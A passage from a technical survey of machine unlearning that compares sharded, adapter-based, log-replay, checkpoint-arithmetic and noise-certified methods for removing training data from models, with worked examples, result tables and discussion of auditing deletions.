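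SISA avoids or limits three of the four obstacles. It doesn't estimate any example's influence, so the shape of the loss surface doesn't matter. Training randomness is harmless, as it is in full retraining. Path dependence is confined to the affected shard, where the model's owner has to repeat every update that followed the deleted example.

That protection ends as soon as the networks share anything. *IDSISA* (2026) describes a version in which networks from other shards help retrain a network to preserve its accuracy. If someone later deletes data from a helper's shard, that data may already have influenced the network that the helper helped retrain. The deletion is exact only if the owner retrains every network the data could have influenced, directly or through other networks.

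### Rare classes and uneven shards

Random splitting works worst for classes with few examples. According to *GENIU* (2024), earlier research found that SISA becomes unreliable on imbalanced data because some shards contain few examples of the rarer classes. With 10 examples of a class and 20 shards, about 12 shards are likely to have none. The 12 networks trained on those shards can never vote for that class, so they can outvote the other eight even if those eight are right. Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, conclude that unlearning with SISA disadvantages minority classes.

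Sharding can also make recommender systems serve users less equally. *CURE4Rec* (2024) reports that the gap in recommendation quality between active users and everyone else, which favored active users, was larger for methods that use shards than for a method that doesn't. Adding more shards widened the gap and lowered overall quality. Two methods that grouped active users together produced a larger gap than random sharding did.

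Non-random shards can still save time. An owner who knows which people are likely to request deletion can put those people's data into a few small shards, so that their requests don't affect the others. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this with three countries whose residents requested deletion at different rates. Retraining involved fewer examples, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that people a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and that grouping them together could make its predictions even less fair.

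The best way to split the data also depends on what people ask to delete. Random slices suit requests to delete single examples. But *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) points out that deleting a whole class affects every slice, so it puts different classes in different slices.

### Small adapters on a shared model

Training 20 complete language models is rarely practical, so newer methods keep one large pre-trained model fixed and isolate the deletable data in small additions to it. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, call their version S³T. It uses LoRA, a method that leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

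new W = W + XᵀY

If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and X and Y have 8 rows each, the addition has 65,536 adjustable weights instead of 16.8 million.

S³T trains each layer's addition on a different set of slices. The owner trains the top layer's addition on slice 1, freezes it, then trains the next layer's addition on slices 1 and 2, and so on downwards. To delete an example from slice 3, the owner switches off every addition that trained on that slice. This takes no retraining, but deleting an example from slice 1 means switching off every addition.

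The owner therefore prepares several models per shard with the slices in rotated orders, such as 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 model can still use slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the owner switches to the 3-4-1-2 model, which can still use slices 3 and 4.

For comparison, suppose the owner of a SISA system also avoids retraining and just falls back on older checkpoints. With 5 shards of 4 slices, the system fails once requests have reached the first slice of every shard. If requests fall on the 20 slices at random, the expected number before failure is

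20 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 46

In the experiment, SISA failed after about 40 deletion requests. With four rotated orders per shard, failure requires at least one deletion from each of the 20 slices, which takes about 72 requests on average. Using more than one order per slice would not postpone failure further.

The slice-by-slice training did little harm to language models' test scores. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, fine-tuned this way on a set of instructions, scored 51.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest loss was 3.3 points, for the 7-billion-weight version on a test of truthfulness. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured deletion time only on CIFAR-10, where 1,000 requests took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with their method, and 25 times as long with full retraining after every request.

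They describe S³T as exact because no active part of the model has trained on the deleted example. This doesn't quite meet Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, because retraining would still use the rest of slice 3, while S³T loses it along with the deleted example. The two distributions therefore differ until the owner retrains.

### Prompts for separate groups of data

A prompt, rather than an adapter, can hold the influence of the deletable data. *LMEraser* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers. It freezes a large network trained on public images and groups similar private images into clusters. For each cluster, it trains a small output layer and a prompt, which here is a frame of adjustable pixels around the image. A new image uses the prompt and output layer of the nearest cluster, and a deletion requires retraining only the affected cluster's prompt and output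 layer.

A deletion took between 12 and 214 seconds, depending on the data set, while SISA and full retraining took days. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because SISA and full retraining also retrained the large network, which contains no private data. A fairer comparison is with retraining a single prompt for all the private data, which took 3,185 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 28 seconds for one cluster's prompt. Deleting half of the private images in CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 69.5%.

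The clusters also depend on private data. Xu and colleagues form them from a random sample of images and then assign the other images to the nearest cluster, so deleting an image from the sample means forming the clusters again.

The owner of a language model can put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. The weights then never contain the examples, so deleting one only requires leaving it out of later prompts. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) compares this method with SISA fine-tuning. Deleting from the prompt takes almost no computation, but the model has to process the examples again for every query. The paper also recommends moving data that someone may want deleted out of pre-training and into fine-tuning, since deleting pre-training data efficiently remains an open problem.

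### Switchable neurons for each source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses the pre-training data directly. Earlier designs gave each source of text its own expert, a separate module that the owner can remove. But the model grows with the number of sources, and its experts cannot learn from one another's data.

The NULLs model has shared neurons that are always on and others, called sinks, that are on only for certain sources. A version with a billion weights was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 sinks it used. A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sinks, because updates from other articles interfere with them less than with the shared neurons. To unlearn an article, the owner stops using its combination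 of sinks.

The researchers measured knowledge by how much more probability the model assigned to a correct answer than to plausible wrong ones. Without an article's sinks, the model lost facts that a retrained model also lacked and kept facts that appeared elsewhere. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of facts at similar rates. In another test, the researchers removed the Harry Potter books from the models and then trained them on part of the text again. NULLs relearned the text about as slowly as a model that had never trained on the books, while a model unlearned with NPO recovered within 10 steps. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

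This is approximate unlearning because the shared neurons train on every article. When Ghosal and colleagues made the sinks of different articles overlap more, slightly more knowledge leaked into the shared neurons. They tested only deletions that matched a source defined before training.

Switching off a combination of sinks leaves the article's information in the weights, and anyone with the weights and the title can switch the sinks back on. The owner can instead permanently erase the article's 100 sinks, but each sink also serves about 75,000 other articles. Each erasure removes 1.25% of the pool, so erasing about 55 articles one after another would remove half of it.

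## Replaying a logged training run without the deleted examples

An owner who wants a single ordinary network can keep a log of the training run instead of changing the model's design with shards, adapters or switchable neurons. After a deletion request, the owner goes back to a checkpoint from before the data was first used and repeats the rest of the run without that data. Abdullah X developed this approach for language models in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025). The paper's first version had only a small demonstration on an ordinary processor. A 2026 revision added tests on graphics processors (GPUs), with models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

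### A log of instructions

The idea comes from databases, which write each change to a log before making it so they can rebuild their contents after a crash. Amnesiac unlearning logs weight changes, each as large as the model, while *Unlearning at Scale* logs only the instructions for each step.

Training programs for large models often split a batch into microbatches small enough to fit in memory, add up their gradients, and then make one update. For every microbatch, the log has a 32-byte record with a code for the examples and their order, the seed, the learning rate, the update number, and a mark showing whether the update follows immediately. A separate file links each code to the examples' identifiers. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the log and this file took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The owner also has to store the checkpoints, and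 the paper doesn't give their total size.

To delete data, the program loads the latest checkpoint saved before any of the deleted examples contributed to training. It then replays the log from that point, replacing each deleted example with a dummy text whose loss has zero weight. All the other examples keep their original positions, seeds and learning rates.

Two further rules keep the deleted examples from affecting the updates. The loss is a sum over examples rather than an average, because dropping an example from an average would give the others in its microbatch more weight. The program also skips any update that has no retained examples, because the optimizer's running averages from earlier steps would otherwise still move the weights.

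### Why the weights come out equal

The replay is compared with a separate run that Abdullah X calls the oracle. The oracle starts from the same checkpoint and follows the same log with the same dummies, but its data store still contains the deleted texts. The replay reads from a new store without them.

The proof that both runs end with the same weights is by induction. At the checkpoint, the two runs have identical weights and optimizer states. At each microbatch after that, both process the same retained examples, insert the same dummies, and use the same seed and learning rate. If identical inputs always produce identical results, then states that match before a microbatch also match after it, and so they match through the end of training.

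This argument holds whatever the shape of the loss surface and however early updates affect later ones, because the program reruns all the later updates. The hard part is ensuring that identical inputs give identical results, which requires the same type of GPU, the same software versions, the same number format and only deterministic routines. The checkpoint must also include the optimizer state.

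Changing the hardware is enough to make a replay differ from the original run. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* tested this on a small digit-recognition network with deterministic settings. Recomputing a training step on the same GPU gave exactly the same weights, but using a different model of GPU changed them by about 10⁻⁶. Because changing a single bit can lead training to a different network, an owner who replaces the GPUs may no longer be able to replay old runs.

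### Results on three language models

All three models were pre-trained before the logged runs, which trained the Pythia models further on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Llama on TOFU's invented authors.

| Model | Weights | Deleted data | Replay compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162 million | Four different sets, from 0.1% to 5% | Identical in all four cases |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.78 billion | A random 5% (1,013 of 20,256 passages) | Identical |
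| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50 billion | 10% (400 of 4,000 questions) | Identical |

"Identical" here means every bit of the weights and optimizer state matched. Replaying each run with nothing deleted also reproduced the original model exactly, so the log contained everything that affected training.

The oracle and the replay share most of their code, as Abdullah X points out, so a mistake in that code could affect both and go unnoticed. The tests show that the process is repeatable and works without the deleted texts. The claim that a dummy removes an example's influence rests on the reasoning behind the rules, since no independently written program checked it.

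The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the model forgets what it learned from the deleted examples. The Llama run used a very low learning rate, so the model may have learned few of the facts. Its average probability for the correct answers about the deleted authors was 0.168 before deletion and 0.167 afterwards.

### Several models "trained without the data"

Abdullah X also tried two other ways of leaving out the deleted examples from Pythia 160M's training. Filtering drops them from their microbatches without adding dummies in their place. Repacking regroups the retained examples into new, full batches. The table shows how far the final weights were from the oracle's.

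| Deleted passages | Updates to repeat | Dummies | Filtering | Repacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in training | 1,266 | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 1,016 | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 516 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 1,266 | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

Repacking can change the final weight, as in a model with one weight and the loss (w − x)²/2. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.25, and each update uses the sum of the gradients in a batch. The batches are (8, 4) and (2, 6), and the owner deletes the 8. With a dummy in its place, the first batch moves the weight to 1 and the second moves it to 2.5. Repacking gives the batches (4, 2) and (6), which move the weight to 1.5 and then to 2.625, even though both runs train only on 4, 2 and 6.

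The result for filtering is more surprising because an example that counts zero times adds nothing to the gradient, so in exact arithmetic filtering and dummies would give the same updates. The difference probably comes from rounding, because a smaller microbatch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. That would explain why deleting 20 early passages moved the weights about as far as deleting 1,013 random ones, and why the distance was smaller when fewer updates remained to amplify the rounding differences.

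More than one model can therefore count as "the model trained without the data", even with a fixed seed. Abdullah X argues that an owner must specify the target run before claiming an exact match. Dummies suit an owner who has to reconstruct a particular run, while repacking is closer to what an independent developer would do with the retained data.

The choice also affects whether replay meets the usual definition of exact unlearning. After a random 5% deletion, a repacked run would need about 1,203 updates instead of 1,266, and its learning rate would fall on a different schedule. The replayed model still depends on how many examples the owner deleted and where they appeared in the training order, but not on their content. It matches retraining only if "retraining" means following the original training plan with gaps where the deleted examples were.

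### How far back the replay has to start

Suppose training passes through the data once, and m deleted examples are scattered at random over T positions. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches with the same expected length, so the first deleted example comes, on average, at position

(T + 1)/(m + 1)

Everything from there on needs replaying. Even with a checkpoint in exactly the right place, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

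m/(m + 1)

On average, the program has to replay 50% of the run to delete one example, 95% to delete 20 and 99.9% to delete 1,013. In the test with Pythia 2.8B, the first deleted passage came at step 2, so the program had to start from the beginning. The replay took 3,136 seconds, and the original run took 3,183.

Training for several epochs increases the share of the run that must be repeated, because every example already appears in the first epoch. With E epochs, deleting one random example means repeating 1 − 1/(2E) of the run on average, or 90% for five epochs. For the 182 epochs that Cadet and colleagues used, the share would be 99.7%.

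Replay saves a lot of computation only when the deleted data came late in training. For the 203 late passages, the program repeated 41% of the updates. An owner who expects deletion requests for certain data could therefore train on it last. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent usually took longest to make a model forget the data it had learned last.

Logging must be set up before training starts, so the method cannot help with models that companies have already trained without it. All the exact results come from runs on a single GPU. The largest models train on thousands of GPUs, which add their gradients together in an order that can vary. *Unlearning at Scale* describes how to keep this order constant but does not test that procedure.

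Abdullah X also did not test a series of deletions. After the first replay, the later checkpoints of the original run still contain the deleted data's influence. The owner would have to discard them and use new checkpoints from the replay for the next request.

### Subtracting a change computed at an earlier checkpoint

An owner without a log may still have old checkpoints, which developers routinely save in case training crashes. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use them in a method called Model State Arithmetic (MSA). They take a checkpoint from before the forget set first appeared, with weights θ₀, and fine-tune it on the forget set to get θ₁. They also fine-tune θ₀ on an equally large sample of the retain set to get θ₂. The unlearned model is then

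new weights = final weights − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

The constants α and β set the size of the two corrections. Rezaei and colleagues chose the values by testing them on part of the benchmark.

MSA needs far less computation than replay because the amount depends on the size of the forget set, not on how much training came afterwards. To remove 400 TOFU questions, the researchers trained for five epochs on those questions and another five on 400 retained ones.

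MSA is approximate because the forget set's effect at the checkpoint differs from its effect on the finished model. In the earlier two-step example, training ended at 1.5 and the correct weight was 0.5. Fine-tuning the checkpoint at 0 on the deleted example changes the weight by 2. With α = 1, MSA subtracts this whole change and ends at −0.5, the same mistake as amnesiac unlearning. With α = 0.5, it reaches the correct weight exactly, because the later training step had halved the deleted example's effect. In a deep network, the right factor differs from one direction to another, so a single α can't be right for all of them.

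Rezaei and colleagues tested how old the checkpoint can be. Their main model was OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from its pre-training on about 4 trillion tokens. They trained the finished model on data from three benchmarks and then removed some of it:

- **TOFU.** A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer about a deleted author was closest to the retrained model's answer, the true answer or a wrong one.
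- **RESTOR.** The forget set contains false statements about well-known people and things, and the test is whether the model recovers the correct facts.
- **MUSE-Books.** The task is to forget 4 of 29 books. The privacy score compares a membership attack's success with its success on the retrained model, so 0 is best.

| Model | TOFU: closest to the retrained model's answer | TOFU: knowledge of retained authors | RESTOR: accuracy | MUSE-Books: privacy score |
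|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 94% | 37.6% | −100 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 31% | 64% | 45.7% | 56 |
| MSA, 2.2 trillion | 40% | 85% | 46.2% | 74 |
| MSA, 3.7 trillion | 44% | 85% | 47.3% | 28 |
| MSA, 3.9 trillion | 45% | 83% | 47.6% | 23 |
| MSA, just before the benchmark data | 42% | 82% | 47.8% | 15 |
| NPO | 30% | 76% | 34.7% | −100 |
| RMU | 8% | 94% | 36.0% | −18 |
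| Retrained | 99% | 100% | 49.8% | 0 |

On TOFU and RESTOR, a checkpoint 300 billion tokens old worked about as well as the latest one. The oldest checkpoint clearly did damage on TOFU, where knowledge of the retained authors fell to 64%. On RESTOR it still recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because false statements have a distinctive effect on the weights.

The checkpoint must be from before the model trained on the forget set. When the researchers computed the change from the finished model instead, as an older method does, only 26% of the TOFU answers were closest to the retrained model's. They also trained a smaller Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. When MSA used checkpoints from before TOFU, the resulting answers did not differ significantly from the retrained model's (p = 0.42 and 0.70). When it used a checkpoint from between TOFU and the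 web text, they did (p = 10⁻⁹).

The best TOFU result is 45%, compared with 99% for the retrained model, but the retrained model is scored against its own answers. Those answers contain made-up facts about authors who were not in its training data, and a second retrained model would probably produce different ones. Without a score for a second retrained model, it is hard to say how far MSA falls short.

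The privacy results are weaker than Rezaei and colleagues suggest. They count a lower success rate for the membership attack as better, but the goal is to match the retrained model's rate. On one version of the attack, where 0.5 is guessing, the score was 0.45 for the retrained model and 0.04 after MSA with the checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens. An attacker could exploit a score that far below 0.5 by reversing the test's answers. With the latest checkpoint, MSA's score was 0.37. GradDiff came closer to the target with 0.50, but it did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the retained books.

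MSA uses part of the training history, so the impossibility claim of Yu and colleagues doesn't apply to it. But it has no proven bound on the remaining error, and the owner has to know when the deleted data first appeared.

### Proving that a deletion took place

A person who asked for deletion can't tell from the weights whether the owner carried it out, because the same weights may be reachable with or without the deleted data, as Thudi and colleagues argued in their paper on auditable definitions. A training log seems to solve this problem. The owner gives an auditor all the checkpoints and batches, and the auditor recomputes each step from the checkpoint before it. The auditor accepts the log if every result is within a small tolerance of the next checkpoint.

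Someone who has stolen only the final model would find it hard to fake such a log, but the owner already has a genuine one and only needs to replace the batches that contained the deleted data. Small errors cannot build up, because the auditor starts each step from a logged checkpoint.

Suitable replacements exist because a large batch averages out the differences between its examples. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples, the chance that a batch of b examples gives an update more than ε away from the overall average is at most

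σ²/(bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source therefore tend to produce nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues searched for replacements on a small digit-recognition network, and the best batches of 1,000 images left an error of about 10⁻⁶. They concluded that an auditor has to check the procedure itself, because an owner can fake the log too.

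Later work suggests that such forgery is harder than it first looked. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a given training step. These conditions are quick to check and held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* reports that, with 32-bit numbers, replacing a whole batch left errors at least 10,000 times as large as ordinary hardware noise. The gap was much narrower in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Abdullah X used. In that format, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes left an error about as large as the noise.

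Exact replay lets an auditor with the same hardware and software set the tolerance to zero. An approximate replacement would then fail, but an exact duplicate of the deleted example in the retain set would still pass.

Recomputing the steps also doesn't show how the owner chose the data. Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, which proves that a program ran as stated, but they note that an owner could run the stated program on batches picked to imitate the deleted ones. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines cryptographic proofs of unlearning with defences against two known ways of finding such batches. *Unlearning at Scale* has no comparable protection. Its checksums reveal accidental changes, but an owner could replace both a file and its checksum.

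Another option is to test the algorithm statistically. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) add a random half of a set of candidate batches to the training data. After training, the algorithm unlearns that half, and the auditor guesses from the resulting model which batches were added. If unlearning worked, about half of the guesses should be right. A higher success rate over many runs gives a lower bound on ε, the measure of how far unlearned and retrained models can differ.

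The bounds on ε were very small for methods with proved guarantees, but often exceeded 50 for common methods without them, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is no protection. The audit can refute a claim but not prove one. It also tests the algorithm in general, so it cannot show that an owner used the algorithm for a particular request.

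Even a correct and fully audited deletion can expose the deleted data. Suppose an owner publishes the average of 1, 2 and 9, which is 4. The owner then deletes the 9 and publishes the new average, 1.5, which is what retraining without the 9 would give. Anyone who saw both averages and knows how many numbers there were can work out that the deleted number was 3 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 9.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, conclude from attacks of this kind that requiring a model to match retraining keeps it consistent with the remaining data but doesn't guarantee privacy. They cite a task that a system can perform privately if nobody deletes anything, but where a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all of the remaining data. They therefore treat privacy as a separate requirement that covers everything the owner publishes before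 and after each deletion. For statistics such as counts, they show that an owner can meet both requirements by adding random noise that doesn't depend on the data.

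## Adding noise so that the deleted data cannot be detected

Replaying a log recovers the exact retrained weights but usually means repeating most of the training run. The model's owner can instead accept weights close to the retrained ones and add enough random noise to hide the difference. This is called certified unlearning, and Guo and colleagues applied it to linear models. The owner has to know in advance how large the difference could be, which is harder to work out for deep networks.

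### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never used the forget set. For every set S of possible models,

Pr(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(reference model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how much more probable any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. The number δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break this limit.

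With ε = 1, probabilities can differ by up to a factor of e, or about 2.72. Ignoring δ, an outcome that has a 10% probability for the reference model must have a probability between 3.7% and 27% for the unlearned one. An attacker who initially considers the two models equally likely can be at most 73% sure which one it is after seeing the weights. With ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%, which offers little protection.

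The reference model can differ from an ordinary retrained model. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) mainly use a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure as the unlearned one in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. The guarantee therefore does not ensure the model's quality. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that an owner could satisfy the guarantee by drawing random weights from the same distribution every time.

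### Hiding a known distance

Suppose a model has one weight, which is 1.0 after retraining and 1.1 after unlearning. Without noise, anyone who knows both values can tell the models apart. If the owner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 before publishing the weight, a published value of 1.5 is only 1.2 times as probable after unlearning as after retraining. This ratio exceeds 2.72 only for values above about 3.4, which occur after unlearning about one time in a million.

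Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rule. If the two sets of weights are at most Δ apart, it is enough to add independent noise to every weight with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 4.84 × Δ/ε. The owner has to add noise to every weight because the difference could lie in any direction.

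The rule works only if the owner can prove a value for Δ. In the earlier model with two valleys, one Newton step moved the weight to about 0.98. If retraining had ended at the bottom of the same valley, at 0.974, noise of 0.034 would hide the difference at ε = 1. But retraining ended at −1.02, so the noise would have to be about 9.7, which would move the weight far outside both valleys.

### Where convex models get their bound

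In a convex model whose loss curves upwards by at least K in every direction, the distance between the original and retrained minimum has a simple limit. At the original minimum, the retained gradients add up to the negative of the deleted ones. If the owner deletes m of n examples and no deleted example's gradient is longer than G, the average retained gradient is at most mG/(n − m). A slope of that size can reach zero within a distance of

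mG / (K(n − m))

In the earlier example, removing the 9 from 1, 2 and 9 gives 5/(1 × 2) = 2.5, which is exactly how far the average moves.

The convex proof relies on a single minimum that every training run converges to and that moves only slightly after a deletion. Mu and Klabjan point out that deep networks generally have no such minimum.

Even in convex models, a series of deletions is harder to hide than a single one, because an attacker can compare all the published models. Kuang and Xia studied this problem for models with a linear predictor in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026). If the owner draws fresh noise for each model, allowing up to M deletions requires about M times the noise variance needed to publish just one model after M deletions. Keeping the old noise and adding a little more each time avoids this increase, since the new noise has to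 hide only the change in the error since the last model.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues avoid the problem of bounding the distance by limiting it themselves. Their main method has five steps:

1. If the vector of trained weights is longer than C₀, shrink it to length C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained examples, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Update the weights with this gradient and some weight decay, then add Gaussian noise to every weight.
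4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guarantee holds.
5. Continue ordinary training on the retain set, without clipping or noise, to recover accuracy.

Each noisy update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − γ × (clipped gradient + λw(t)) + noise

where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The last step does not weaken the guarantee because it uses no deleted data. If an attacker can't tell two models apart, further training of both on the same retained data doesn't help.

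The proof compares this run with an imaginary one that starts from a retrained model. After the first step, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart, whatever the shape of the loss surface. In ordinary training on a non-convex loss, this distance could grow by a constant factor with every update. Clipping prevents this, because two gradients of length C₁ or less can push the models apart by at most 2γC₁ in each update. Weight decay also pulls the models together.

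Meanwhile, the noise in each step hides part of the distance. In the measure that the proof uses, hiding a distance a costs an amount proportional to a²/σ². Hiding a distance of 10 all at once costs 100/σ², but hiding it in ten pieces of length 1 costs only 10/σ². This is why more noisy steps strengthen the guarantee. Without weight decay, Koloskova and colleagues prove that T steps are enough if

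σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)) × (C₀ + γC₁T)²

The required noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(γC₁) steps. Beyond that, the distance added by new gradients outweighs the benefit of more steps. With C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the minimum is at 100 steps, each with a noise standard deviation of about 2.0. Adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of 9.7.

The smaller figure helps less than it seems to, because 100 independent additions of noise of size 2.0 combine to about 20. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, since it requires proportionally more steps and leaves the total unchanged. The method therefore depends on training to repair the damage from the noise.

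A second version clips the weights to length C₂ before adding noise at each step. Any two clipped models are then at most 2C₂ apart, so the noise makes their distributions overlap, and each step multiplies δ by a factor below 1. If σ is 2C₂ and ε is 1, the factor is about 0.13, so six steps bring δ below 10⁻⁵.

Neither version requires the loss to be convex or even smooth, and the owner can train the original model with any optimizer. Only the noisy steps must use stochastic gradient descent without momentum.

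### Accuracy and computing time

Koloskova and colleagues tested a network with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and one with about 20,000 on CIFAR-10. They deleted a random 10% of the data and set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many epochs each method took to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
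| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving was between a third and a half at the lowest target but less than a quarter at the highest. An accuracy of 50% is also poor for CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90%.

In one run, 30 noisy steps lowered accuracy almost to zero. Ordinary training then overtook retraining after about one epoch.

They also took a ResNet-18 trained on public images, kept it fixed, and trained a small three-layer network on its outputs, so only the small network needed noise. It reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining.

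Differentially private training can also give a guarantee, by adding noise from the start so that no single example has much effect on the model. It needs no further noise after a deletion request, but its protection weakens quickly as the number of deleted examples grows. On CIFAR-100, models trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with a much looser ε of 50 and a forget set of only 0.5%.

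### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

In Rewind-to-Delete, the owner goes back K steps from the end of training, runs K steps of gradient descent on the retain set, and adds noise once at the end. Unlike exact replay, this doesn't require a checkpoint from before the deleted data first appeared. An owner without a saved checkpoint can reconstruct one by solving for the earlier weights step by step, though this became unstable when going back more than about half of the run.

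The proof limits how quickly the original run and a retraining run can separate. Both start from the same weights. At each step, the deleted examples push them apart a little, and the existing distance can grow by a factor of up to about 1 + ηL, where η is the learning rate and L limits how fast the gradient changes between nearby weights. When the forget set is a small share of the data, the final distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is at most about

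(2mG / (Ln)) × ((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K)

This bound reaches zero when K = T, which is full retraining, but most of the drop comes when K is close to T. With ηL = 0.01 and 1,000 training steps, repeating half of the run lowers the required noise by less than 1%, and repeating 90% lowers it by only 37%.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, gradients of limited length, a fixed learning rate and gradients computed on the full training set. Practical networks rarely meet these conditions. Mu and Klabjan replaced ReLU with a smooth function, left out batch normalization and used large mini-batches instead of the full data. They also estimated L and G from samples, so the certificate is imprecise. Their printed formula for L divides the change in weights by the change in gradient, which inverts the ratio the theorem requires, though this may be a misprint.

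In their largest experiment, a ResNet-18 classified celebrities' faces as male or female, and the owner removed some of the people, which deleted about 2% of the images. Rewinding 19% of the run took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training. The results below are on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Test images | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without noise | 0.984 | 0.999 |
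| Retrained, without noise | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Rewound 19%, without noise | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Rewound 19%, with noise | 0.956 | 0.941 |

Rewinding alone closed about half the gap between the original and retrained models' scores on the forget set. Adding noise lowered the score further, but it also lowered the score on test images, so part of the apparent forgetting is general damage to the model.

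The noise had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, chosen to preserve accuracy rather than to reach a particular ε. Mu and Klabjan say that all the certified methods they tested needed very high values of ε to give reasonable accuracy, and that ε then serves only as a relative scale.

### A Newton step for non-convex losses

Zhang and colleagues combine a damped Newton step with a limit on the weights. During training, they keep the length of the weight vector at or below C. They then take the Newton step with damping constant λ and add noise. If M limits how fast the Hessian changes and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue, they prove that the result is at most

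2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

from the retrained weights. The basic theorem assumes that training reaches the best weights within the limit, although an extension allows it to stop earlier with a small gradient. It also requires λ to exceed the largest curvature in any direction.

In a non-convex model, λ_min is typically zero or negative, and the bound is then at least 2C. But any two weight vectors of length C or less are already within 2C of each other, so the owner could skip the Newton step, add noise to the original weights and have an equally good certificate.

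The experiments show the same limit. For a network on CIFAR-10 with C = 20, the calculated bound on the distance from the retrained weights fell from 35,078 without damping to 43.8 with very strong damping. The actual distance was about 26. Hiding a distance of 43.8 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would take noise of about 212 per weight, but Zhang and colleagues added noise of 0.001.

They report values of ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. A δ of 1 guarantees nothing, because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. They also set M and λ_min by hand, since finding true values for a real network can be intractable.

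The method was more than ten times as fast as retraining and hardly affected test accuracy. But judged by accuracy on the forget set, it unlearned almost nothing. The unlearned CIFAR-10 network still classified 87.8% of that set correctly, compared with 88.0% before unlearning and 82.7% after retraining.

| Method | Main assumptions | Do practical networks meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | None about the loss; clipped updates with noise | Yes |
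| Rewinding | Smooth loss, limited gradients, full-batch training at a fixed learning rate | Rarely |
| Newton step | Slowly changing Hessian, limited weights, training that ends near a minimum | Partly, but the constants are usually unknown |

### Whether the old model is still useful

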